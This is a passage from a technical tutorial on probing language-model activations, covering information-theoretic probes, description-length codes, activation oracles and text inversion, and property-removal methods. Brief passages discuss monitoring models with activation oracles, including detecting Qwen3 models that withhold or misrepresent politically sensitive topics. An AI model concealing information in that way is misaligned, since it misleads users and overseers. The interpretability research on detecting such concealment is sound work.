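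2. The model computes $R$ from the text $S$ by a fixed procedure. According to the *data-processing inequality*, such a procedure can lose information about the label but can't add any, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$.
3. Two different texts almost never produce exactly the same activation. With unlimited computation, one could therefore work back from the activation to the text, so $I(T;R) \ge I(T;S)$.
4. The two quantities are therefore equal, and the activation holds exactly as much information about the label as the text does.

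(Their example is BERT, which reads in both directions. In a model that reads from left to right, $S$ is the text up to the activation's token.)

A perfect probe would therefore get the same result from every layer of a model. It would also get that result from an untrained model, if that model's activations were also unique to each text. The result would measure how far a text determines its tense, which is a fact about English rather than the model.

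For imperfect probes, the argument favours larger ones. If $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty left after using a particular probe, then

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

and a better probe brings the right-hand side closer to the true value. On this view there is no difference between a probe learning the task and an activation encoding the answer. Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks directly. A lookup table of words and their tags would be the ideal solution to one, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing those that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise this, since knowing a language involves memorising a great many words.

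One proposed control compares the activation with a deliberately reduced version of it, such as a fixed vector for the word alone. Belinkov reports that a later paper, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), found this comparison almost equivalent to control tasks in theory and in practice.

Pimentel and colleagues trained deep probes on BERT's activations and on fixed word vectors in eleven languages. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. Probes reduced it to 0.23 bits using BERT's activations and 0.39 using the word vectors. But in Turkish, 0.36 bits remained with the activations and only 0.23 with the word vectors. Perfect probes would do at least as well with the activations, because an activation also determines the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the shortfall to limited training data.

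The argument is valid, but its first premise poorly describes what most researchers want to know. They usually know that the text determines the answer, and they want to find out whether the model has put that answer in an easily usable form. The argument relies on Shannon's information theory, which doesn't measure ease of use. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) notes that the theory treats the true probabilities as given, so examples add no information. A probe that needs ten examples is then equivalent to one that needs a million. Pimentel and colleagues accept that other researchers may have ease of extraction in mind, and call for a rigorous definition of it.

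### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what a reader can compute. In their example, intercepted coded messages contain information, in Shannon's sense, about the enemy's plans, but they're useless to anyone who can't break the code.

Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of functions a reader may use, such as all linear probes. Each function $f$ takes an input $x$ and gives a probability to every possible label $y$. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is

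$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

The expression in brackets is a penalty, which is 0 if the function gives the correct label a probability of 1, and 1 bit if it gives it 50%. The symbol $\inf$ means the lowest average penalty that any function in the set can reach. *V-information* is the amount by which seeing the input lowers it:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

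where $\varnothing$ means no input. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose an activation has two entries. Past-tense sentences produce $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$, other sentences produce $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$, and all four activations are equally common. No weighted sum of the entries helps predict the tense, so the best linear probe gives every sentence a 50% chance of being past tense, and the linear V-information is 0 bits. A probe that can multiply the two entries gets every label right, so the V-information for that kind of probe is 1 bit. If the model's next layer multiplies the entries, the linear V-information rises from 0 to 1 bit because tense has become easier to read, although the Shannon information stays the same.

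The theory doesn't say how to choose the set of functions $\mathcal V$. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) treat the choice as a hypothesis about how a model encodes a property, and they say researchers should justify the choice on grounds outside the theory. They also note that V-information doesn't account for how many examples a probe needs, because its definition assumes that the best function in $\mathcal V$ is already known.

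A probe trained on limited data may be far from the best possible probe. *Cosine Misleads* trained linear probes on five versions of a model that answers questions about images. All five beat the random-answer control by more than 25 points. But three had a higher average penalty than a predictor that ignores the activation and uses only how common each answer is, so their measured information was zero. Those probes were probably overconfident, because the penalty is 6.6 bits when a probe gives the correct answer a probability of only 1%.

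### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include the effort of learning in the score. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have a set of activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both had the same trained probe, the number of bits needed for each label would be $-\log_2$ of the probability the probe gives it. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get it to him.

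With the *online code*, Alice and Bob train the probe as they go. Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. Both then train identical probes on that block, and Alice uses the probe to send the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. The total is

$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

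where $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $q_{b-1}(y_j \mid x_j)$ is the probability that the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$ gives to the correct label $y_j$ for activation $x_j$.

For example, we might train one probe on model A and another on model B, using the same 800 sentences, half of them in the past tense. After training on all 800, both probes are 95% accurate on new sentences, but the probe on A learned faster. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that a probe with accuracy $a$ always gives its chosen answer a probability of $a$. Encoding each label then takes an average of $-a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$ bits, which is 0.47 at 90% accuracy and 0.29 at 95%.

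| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Accuracy, A | Bits, A | Accuracy, B | Bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | None | 50% | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 90% | 47 | 60% | 97 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 95% | 57 | 75% | 162 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 95% | 115 | 90% | 188 |
| Total | | | 319 | | 547 |

The final accuracies are the same, but A's labels take 42% fewer bits. If Bob had the final probe from the start, all 800 labels would take about 229 bits with either model. The remaining 90 bits for A and 318 for B are needed because Bob has to learn the probe. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this excess as the area between the learning curve and its final level. Researchers had long treated the excess as the size of the trained model in bits, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that it can serve as an upper bound on a measure of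 that size.

Voita and Titov also use a *variational code*, whose length directly includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, with more bits for weights that need high precision. In their experiments the two codes gave similar results. On ELMo's word-level vectors, a large probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags than on the real ones, at 96.3% against 93.7%, but the random tags took 302,000 bits to encode and the real ones 173,000. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags eight times, but the real tags always had the shorter code. For named entities, accuracy was 95.0% on trained ELMo and 93.5% on a version with random weights above the word level, while the code lengths were 27,000 and 35,000 bits.

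*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that code length depends on how the probe is trained, so two laboratories with different settings may get different totals. The total also grows with the number of labels, so a figure such as 27,000 bits means little without another for the same dataset. The two codes don't always agree. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which variational codes were often much too long. Most importantly, a short code doesn't rule out shortcuts. If the ending "-ed" is easy to detect and usually gives the right answer, a probe will learn it quickly and the code will be short.

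### Choosing a probe, a dataset and a baseline

A linear probe is usually the best place to start, because it tends to be selective without much tuning. The difference in size can be enormous. For activations with 4,096 entries, the linear probe in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) has 4,097 parameters, while the nonlinear one, with 256 hidden units, has 1,049,089. If there is reason to think that a model encodes a property nonlinearly, Belinkov cites a proposal to report accuracy for a range of probe sizes. Accuracy that rises only when the probe becomes very large suggests that the probe is doing much of the work. (An activation oracle is a language model with its own knowledge of grammar and the world, so it needs other controls as well.)

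If a task is too complex for a small probe to learn from scratch, a probe that fits a very large dataset must be using information from the model. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) shows that if the model has no information about the labels, a probe whose weights can hold $P$ bits can beat guessing on $N$ training examples by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{P/N}$. A linear probe with 4,097 weights of 32 bits each can hold about 131,000 bits, so this bound is of little use unless the dataset has many more examples than that.

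Most datasets are far smaller. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) trained linear probes on about 100 examples per class, and notes that a few hundred examples have been enough in other recent work. Zhu and colleagues tried to calculate how many are necessary. They use a standard worst-case formula for how far a trained probe's accuracy can be from that of the best possible probe:

$$\text{margin} = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}}$$

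Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of possible probes, and $\delta = 10^{-8}$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For activations with 4,096 entries and a margin of 5 points, they calculate that about 40,000 examples are needed. But they take $|\mathcal F|$ to be $2^{32} \times 4{,}097$, whereas 4,097 weights with $2^{32}$ possible values each allow $(2^{32})^{4097}$ combinations. With that number, the formula gives about 73 million examples. Since probes often work well with a few hundred, this worst-case figure is a poor estimate of how many are needed in practice.

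It is more useful to train the probe on 1%, 10% and 100% of the data and report all three scores. Doing so would have revealed the weakness of Zhang and Bowman's untrained network. Selectivity needs more data than accuracy does because it is the difference between two estimates. Zhu and colleagues' guaranteed margin is therefore twice as wide for selectivity, and narrowing it to the width for accuracy would take four times as many examples.

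The choice of baseline depends on the claim.

| Claim | Comparison | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training made the property easier to read | The same probe on untrained copies of the model | Whether the probe uses the property or a shortcut |
| Context adds something to the word itself | A probe on the word's vector, with and without the activation | Whether the model or the probe interpreted the context |
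| The probe didn't just memorise words | A control task, or test words absent from training | Whether it uses other cues, such as word endings |
| The property takes little effort to extract | The code length for another layer or model | Whether the easy cue is the property itself |

To test the second claim, researchers have often trained one probe on the activation and another on the word's vector, then subtracted the scores. The difference can be badly misleading. Suppose a word's identity determines its part of speech 90% of the time, and two tags are equally likely the other 10%. A probe on word vectors will score 95%. Now suppose an activation encodes the correct tag for the ambiguous words and nothing about the rest. A probe on this activation might score 30%. The difference of −65 points would suggest that the activation adds nothing to the word's vector, even though a probe given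 both would score 100%.

Hewitt and colleagues therefore give both probes the word's vector $B$. One also gets the activation $R$, and the other gets zeros in its place:

$$\text{score}([B; R]) - \text{score}([B; 0])$$

For parts of speech in ELMo, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of V-information for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. The new method gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline between layers came from information the word already supplied. The two methods gave almost the same results for named entities and sentiment.

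The baseline may matter less when researchers compare versions of one model. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* measured selectivity throughout the training of two small models. The control scores hardly changed, so for parts of speech and named entities the selectivity curve had nearly the same shape as the accuracy curve. On two tasks about grammatical dependencies, selectivity rose steadily but stayed negative, so the trend alone would not have shown that the probes learned arbitrary labels better than real ones throughout training.

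## When the reader reconstructs the text

An activation oracle is a language model that had already learned facts such as where Paris is before it was given any activations. It can therefore answer some questions by text inversion, which means reconstructing the input text from the activation and then using its own knowledge to answer. A linear probe has only the information about Paris that its training examples provide.

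In one of Karvonen and colleagues' examples, the target model reads "The city of Paris is in Italy" and the oracle has to answer "Is this statement true?" Text inversion would work like this:

1. The target model processes the sentence, and the experimenter keeps an activation from near the end.
2. The oracle recovers "Paris" and "Italy" from the activation.
3. The oracle draws on its own knowledge that Paris is in France.
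4. It answers "No", which is correct.

None of these steps requires the target model to have represented the statement as false. It may well have done so, but the oracle's answer isn't evidence that it did.

An oracle can also answer correctly without using the activation. This is hard when the question is "Is this statement true?", because the wording is the same for true and false statements. It is much easier with entailment, where the hypothesis in the question often reveals the answer. Two changes to the experiment would show how the oracle reached its "No".

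| What the oracle relies on | Its answer if the target model reads "The city of Paris is in France" | Its answer if the target model reads the original sentence but has been trained to believe it |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | No | No |
| The recovered text and its own knowledge | Yes | No |
| The target model's judgement | Yes | Yes |

Only the test in the last column distinguishes text inversion from reading the target model's judgement. Ordinary datasets can't provide that test because the oracle and the target model agree on the facts in them, such as facts about Paris.

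Oracles are also well practiced at recovering text, since most of their training is predicting the words near an activation. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) argues that this explains many of their apparent successes. It treats the oracle's own knowledge as a separate problem and recommends that every evaluation include a test in which the oracle receives no activation.

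### Passing the tests without any activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested whether a reader needs activations to answer the questions that earlier papers used for evaluation. In these questions, the target model reads a fragment of text and the reader has to supply a related fact. For example, when the fragment mentions paella, the reader has to name the country the dish comes from. In other questions, it has to name the sport an athlete plays or the company that makes a product.

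They compared two readers against a model that received the text and the question but no activations. One reader was Patchscopes, and the other was trained on LatentQA's questions about system prompts. All three used the same underlying model. The table shows average accuracy over six sets of questions.

| What answers the question | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | 64% | 68% |
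| LatentQA reader | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |

On average, neither reader beat the text-only model, but the LatentQA reader for Llama beat it on two of the six sets, both about athletes, by 7 and 8 points. The scoring may have helped this reader, because an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, and the text-only model tended to be wordier.

Li and colleagues then tested whether text inversion could produce scores like these. They trained a separate model, the inverter, on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. They then gave the reconstruction and the question to a Llama model that had no training on activations. It averaged 64%, the same as the LatentQA reader.

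That experiment used the activations of every token in the text, which made reconstruction easy. The reconstructions scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. With only the last token's activation, the score fell to between 6 and 13. These reconstructions still had roughly the right structure, but often the wrong details. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

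Even these poor reconstructions were useful. With the better of two inverters, the ordinary Llama model answered about 30% of the questions correctly. Patchscopes managed about 10% when it read the same layer and made one attempt at each question. (Its 38% in the table comes from inserting each activation into all 32 layers in turn and counting a question as correct if any of the 32 outputs contained the answer.)

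Like verbalizers, text inversion from a single activation should do better on topic and tone than on truth or names. A reader that recovers the wrong stadium can still correctly label the text as being about a sports team. But if it reconstructs "Paris is in Italy" as "Milan is in Italy", it will label a false statement true.

These experiments show that text inversion could explain the readers' scores, but not that it does, since two different methods can have the same accuracy. A tie with the text-only model is also weaker evidence against the reader than it may seem, because the text-only model is a copy of the target model and can recall Spain in the same way when it reads about paella. The reader might be reporting a fact that the target model had already recalled, or recalling the fact itself. We can't distinguish these cases with questions of this kind, since the reader and the target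 model both know where paella comes from.

### Facts that only the target model has learned

Li and colleagues created PersonaQA to separate the target model's knowledge from the reader's. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They fine-tuned the target model on 500 biographies and interviews for each person. In the test, the target model reads only a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the reader has to name one of that person's attributes.

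There are three versions. In the original, each person's attributes suit their name. In the shuffled version, each person gets attributes that belonged to other people. The fantasy version uses invented names and attributes. The table shows how often Llama named the right country.

| Version | Example | Text-only model | LatentQA reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan and likes cricket | 36% | 72% |
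| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz is from France and likes skiing | 2% | 3% |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria and likes Zephyrball | 0% | 0% |

On the original version, the LatentQA reader scores twice as high as the text-only model. But when it received activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, it still named the *original* country 94% of the time. It had evidently recovered the name, or something about it, and guessed where a person with that name would come from, rather than reading the facts from the activations.

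Patchscopes' higher scores on the shuffled version, 24% on sports and 27% on board games, may partly reflect its 32 attempts at each question. With that many attempts, it could sometimes get the right sport just by guessing popular ones. When the text-only model also got 32 attempts, it scored 19% on both topics.

The zeros on the fantasy version are harder to interpret. The target model had learned the facts, since it named the right country 86% of the time when prompted with the start of a sentence. But a reader that has never seen the word "Veloria" is unlikely to produce it, even if the activation clearly encodes that country.

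Li and colleagues therefore built a larger fantasy version, with 200 people and at most ten values for each attribute, and trained the reader on some of the people before its LatentQA training. It averaged 24% on people it had not been trained on. This result does not establish that vocabulary had been the obstacle, because a reader trained on these facts still averaged 27% when given activations from the original Llama model, which had not been trained on any of the people. The original model contained none of these facts, so the correct answers must have come from the reader's own knowledge or from lucky guesses among a few familiar values.

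A linear probe also did poorly, averaging 25% on the larger version. It was trained on only 160 people, using activations with 4,096 entries, so a better probe might find more.

### The oracle's results on PersonaQA

Karvonen and colleagues made their own version of PersonaQA with 100 people and used only the shuffled version, which tests for knowledge specific to the target model while keeping the vocabulary familiar. In their example, shuffling turns Ahmed Hassan from an Egyptian who likes koshari into an Italian who likes jollof rice. An oracle that recovers his name and guesses his country from it will wrongly answer Egypt.

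They fine-tuned copies of three open models on these facts and read the copies with oracles trained only on the original models' activations. The oracles received activations from the whole prompt and answered open-ended questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" Untrained readers were right about 5% of the time and the full oracles about 14%. The figure for Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35%.

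The 5% is probably little more than luck. Often only three to five of the 100 people share a given value, so a reader that always gave the same answer would score 3% to 5%, or more if one value is very common. Some of the 14% may also be luck, because trained oracles are better at giving a short, plausible answer. To measure how much, one could give the oracle one person's activations and score its answer against another person's facts.

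Haiku's 35% is much harder to attribute to luck, and text inversion can't explain it either, because neither the prompt nor the question contains the facts. But the result isn't evidence that varied training data helps, because all the training mixtures for Haiku's oracle gave similar results. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have absorbed the facts differently, or that differences in how they trained its oracle may have mattered.

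They also warn that the fine-tuned models' knowledge was brittle. The models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions like those in the test correctly, but only about 55% of yes/no questions about the same facts, such as "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?", which is barely better than guessing. The facts may therefore not be robustly encoded in the activations, in which case even a perfect reader would get a low score. A model might also retrieve a person's favourite food only when the prompt calls for it, so the food may be missing from the activations for "My name is Ahmed Hassan".

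Oddly, the Llama and Qwen oracles did better on the yes/no questions than the fine-tuned models whose activations they read. The activations may contain information that the models do not use well when answering yes/no questions.

### Keeping the text the same

Another way to rule out text inversion is to give several target models the same text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* did this with models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word. Each of four base models had three versions, one each for "moon", "ship" and "snow". The prompts contained none of these words. At token positions where the text was identical across versions, the verbalizer's descriptions named the model's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time. Recovering the text can't explain this difference, because the text was the same.

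The 2.8% matters as much as the higher figures, because some words appear in descriptions of almost anything. In a similar check on one Qwen model, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* found the word "book" in 40% of the descriptions of versions fine-tuned on other words. A verbalizer could seem good at detecting "book" just because it mentions books so often.

Oracles did much worse when the difference came from earlier text rather than from fine-tuning. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested this by giving Qwen3-32B either a complete problem or one with a crucial fact missing, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The test used 54 fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared in the model's reasoning in both cases. The oracle received the activations from each fragment and was asked whether information was missing. For 53 of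 the fragments, it gave the same answer whether or not the problem was complete, and it never correctly identified what was missing.

Fine-tuning a model to hint at one word may affect its activations almost everywhere, whereas a missing measurement may barely affect the activations at "No, because it's a". A probe trained on the fragments could test this. Bauer and colleagues include a similar test in AObench, in which the tokens stay the same and the earlier context changes. Their improved oracles do substantially better on it than the original.

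### What each control rules out

The table assumes that the reader scores clearly higher than the control or, in the last row, clearly higher than guessing.

| Control | Explanation it removes | Explanation it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question with no activation | The question and the reader's own knowledge were enough | Text inversion, or an unfamiliar prompt that lowered the control's score |
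| Supply an activation from another text | The reader gives the same answers whatever the activation contains | Text inversion |
| Give a text-only model the original text and the question | Anyone with the text could have answered | The reader had better training in answering such questions |
| Reconstruct the text from the activation and give it to a fresh model | The reader only needed the words that an inverter can recover | The reader is a better inverter |
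| Ask about facts absent from the text | The reader recovered the text and reasoned about it | Lucky guesses, and associations with names or other clues |

The Qwen3 models avoid or misrepresent certain topics that are politically sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle could detect whether one of these models was withholding information on such topics. But the oracle started as a copy of Qwen3, so it had already learned the history. When tested without activations, it sometimes revealed more than it did with them. Its training on questions about hidden information seems to have weakened its own censorship. Without this test, the experimenters might have concluded that the oracle got facts from the activations when it had already learned them.

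Shuffling the activations, or a verbalizer's descriptions, also shows how well a reader can score from the test items alone. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) asked a language model judge to pick out a true account of a conversation from eight false ones, most of which changed only a detail or two. A judge given a transcript of the wrong conversation should have scored 0.50 on Denamganaï's measure, but it scored 0.60, so the true accounts were partly recognisable from their wording. Denamganaï therefore reports a gain, calculated like the chance-adjusted score but with 0.60 in place of chance, so that a score of 0.65 is a gain of about 12%.

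Judges that read the right transcript gained 92% to 100%. Judges that read a verbalizer's description of one activation gained only 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. Judges that instead read an activation oracle's answer to a general question gained 19%. The verbalizers and the oracle all lost most of the details that distinguish a true account from a similar false one.

The text-only model and the fresh model with reconstructed text test different things. Suppose an oracle scores 70% on some task, a text-only model 90%, and a fresh model with the reconstructed text 55%. The text-only score shows that the task doesn't require activations, but the oracle's lead over the fresh model shows that it gets more from the activation than the inverter's words convey. The extra information could be the target model's own conclusion about the text, or words that the inverter missed. The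 inverter should also work without seeing the question, as it does in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), so that it can't tailor the text to a likely answer.

### What recovering the text is evidence of

An oracle that recovers "Paris" and "Italy" has still read the activation. If it recovers them from the last token of a text, the target model must have carried information about those words forward to that token, which it didn't have to do. Li and colleagues accept that their text-based questions can show whether a model removes information about its input during processing. The questions can't show whether the model adds anything, such as a judgement that the statement is false.

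The same distinction applies to the other classification tasks. If an oracle recovers the words "no wit" from an activation and calls the review negative, the activation encoded those words, but the oracle may have inferred the sentiment from them itself.

Whether this reconstruction matters depends on what the reader is used for. Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same examples as an oracle, but gave it the full preceding text instead of the activations. In one early run it did about as well as the oracle, though they are too unsure of the result to treat it as strong evidence. They say that if the result held on every task, oracles would be no better than a text-only model for monitoring, but would still be useful for checking whether a particular activation contains some piece of information, or for auditing a different model.

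Denamganaï proves a more general version of this point from the data-processing inequality, which Pimentel and colleagues also used. If the text determines the answer, neither the activation nor anything a reader writes about it can contain more information about that answer than the text does. This applies to nearly every task in Karvonen and colleagues' suite, since a sentence determines its tense, the names in it and, if it is a simple statement, whether it is true. (Entailment also depends on the hypothesis, which the question supplies.) The answer may still be easier to extract from the activation than from the text, but a capable language model rarely needs that help to classify a film review.

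Activations can provide information that the text doesn't when the answer also depends on the target model's weights, as it does for a secret word or Ahmed Hassan's favourite food. Someone with the weights and enough computing power could work out the activations from the text, so they would learn nothing new from them. In practice, though, an auditor who has the weights can't tell what the model has learned just by inspecting them, and the activations may reveal it.

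Denamganaï also tested a question of this kind: when a multiple-choice prompt includes a hint, did the model pick its answer because of it? Running the model again without the hint gave the correct label. A linear probe could detect the hint's effect in the activation, but the verbalizers' descriptions never mentioned the hint. Judges that read those descriptions or an oracle's answers recovered little of what the probe had found.

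## Whether the model uses what can be read from it

A probe can pass every control described so far and still read a property that has no effect on the model's output. The property may be left over from the input. In "They played soccer yesterday", the activation at "soccer" contains information about the words before it, some of which later layers may not use. Or the property may correlate with another property that the model does use. If past-tense sentences mostly come from stories, and the model's predictions depend on recognising stories, a tense probe could do well even if the model doesn't use tense.

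### Encoding a property without needing it

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that their training task doesn't require. They kept only the MultiNLI entailment pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 for training. Tense didn't vary, so it couldn't help a network tell an entailment from a contradiction. They trained the same network architectures on these pairs and on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both sets of networks for tense using Conneau and colleagues' task, on which guessing would score 50%.

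| Network | Probe accuracy, ordinary pairs | Probe accuracy, past tense only |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Recurrent, average over words | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Recurrent, maximum over words | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Recurrent, last word | 80.4% | 78.4% |

Results were similar when the probes tested whether the subject or the object was singular. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the recurrent network that averages over words started from random vectors instead, its probe accuracy on tense was about 61%. Even with random vectors, restricting the training pairs to the past tense made hardly any difference.

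The experiment shows that a network can encode tense without needing it. It doesn't show that usefulness never affects what a network encodes, because tense may be of little use for ordinary entailment pairs too. The restriction was also imperfect, since the automatic labels used to select the pairs matched the probing task's labels only 89% of the time.

Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was unrelated to the answer, yet probes detected it well above chance. The probes were less accurate on networks with smaller vectors, although those networks did the main task just as well. Spare capacity may therefore let irrelevant information survive. Current language models have a great deal of capacity, but they also predict all kinds of text, so almost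 any property will be useful for predicting some of it. For these models, the practical question is whether a property affects a particular output.

### Removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed testing whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and measuring how much worse the model gets at its own task. Their removal method comes from *Null It Out* (2020).

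1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the directions the classifier uses from every activation.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains and remove its directions too. This is necessary because several directions often carry part of the same information.
4. Stop when a new classifier does about as well as always choosing the most common label.
5. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and measure its word predictions.

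Any large change to an activation could do damage, so they also removed an equal number of random directions. The table shows results for the last layer of BERT, which predicted the right word 94% of the time before any removal. (BERT could see the word it had to predict, which is why the figure is so high.)

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | After random removal |
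|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing that information did not lower accuracy. Removing named entity types lowered accuracy by about 11 points, while random removal lowered it by only 1.4. The gap was similar when BERT had to predict a hidden word. Accuracy fell from 57.7% to 48.4% when named entity types were removed, and to 56.9% when random directions were removed. Removing grammatical relations greatly lowered accuracy, but so did removing 738 random directions from activations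 with 768 entries.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy doesn't track a property's importance to the model. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss of word accuracy when the property was removed was close to zero (0.09 in size, with a p-value of 0.87). But raw probe accuracy is a poor basis for this comparison. Named entities have the highest accuracy largely because 86% of the words share one label. If chance is defined as always choosing the most common label, named entities have the lowest chance-adjusted score of the six, and the rank correlation between that score and the loss of word accuracy is 0.60. Six properties are too few to establish either correlation. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because they are easy to read and harmless to remove, and one such property is enough to show that a property can be readable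 without being important.

Removing a property may leave a model's predictions unharmed for several reasons. BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries before its last layer, and removing them from the middle layers did somewhat harm its predictions of hidden words. Later layers can also recompute a removed property from what remains, because the removal takes away only what a linear classifier can find. When the team removed the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes for the tags on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate.

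The layer where a property is easiest to read may differ from the one where it matters most. When words were hidden from the model, probes read their parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers, but removing this information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12.

### A worked example of removing too much

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 if the sentence is in the past tense and −1 if it is in the present tense. The second is 1 if the sentence comes from a story and −1 otherwise. Half of the sentences are in the past tense, and 80% of these come from stories, compared with 20% of the present-tense sentences. The model doesn't use the first entry. When the second is above 0.5, it correctly predicts that dialogue will follow.

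The average past-tense activation is $(1, 0.6)$ and the average present-tense activation is $(-1, -0.6)$. A difference-of-means probe therefore uses the direction $d = (1, 0.6)$, which classifies every sentence correctly. Removing this direction from an activation $a$ gives

$$a' = a - \frac{a \cdot d}{d \cdot d}\,d$$

For a past-tense story, $a \cdot d = 1.6$ and $d \cdot d = 1.36$, so the formula subtracts $(1.18, 0.71)$.

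| Sentence | Share | Before | After | Prediction about dialogue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past, story | 40% | (1, 1) | (−0.18, 0.29) | Wrong |
| Past, other | 10% | (1, −1) | (0.71, −1.18) | Right |
| Present, story | 10% | (−1, 1) | (−0.71, 1.18) | Right |
| Present, other | 40% | (−1, −1) | (0.18, −0.29) | Right |

The model's accuracy falls from 100% to 60%, so a researcher could easily conclude that it had been using tense. If tense and stories were unrelated, $d$ would be $(1, 0)$ and the removal would not lower the model's accuracy.

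Removing a random direction would not expose the mistake, because in an activation with thousands of entries it would barely affect either property. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues give the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrain the later layers. If accuracy recovers, they take this as evidence that the missing property explains the damage. But in this example, adding 0.44 times the tense label to the second entry gives 0.74 for every story and −0.74 for everything else. The retrained layers could therefore predict dialogue perfectly, and the control would support the wrong conclusion. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might use the labels to make up for other information it has lost.

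The removal is also incomplete. Past and present sentences now have the same average, so a new logistic regression would do no better than guessing, but the rule "past if the second entry is positive" is still right 80% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that AUC can stay above 0.5 when two groups have equal averages.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this problem occurs in practice. They trained a classifier to detect contradictions in MultiNLI on data in which the presence of negation words never varied, so it could not learn to rely on them. They then applied the method from *Null It Out* to remove negation. In every dataset where negation and contradiction were correlated, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded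 that the classifier depended on negation.

They also prove that a probe may use a correlated property even when this doesn't improve its accuracy. This can happen if the correlated property helps to separate the examples closest to the probe's dividing line. Even if a probe scores perfectly, its direction may therefore be the wrong one to remove. They propose checking a removal method by trying it on a model known not to use the property, where it should change nothing.

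### More precise removal

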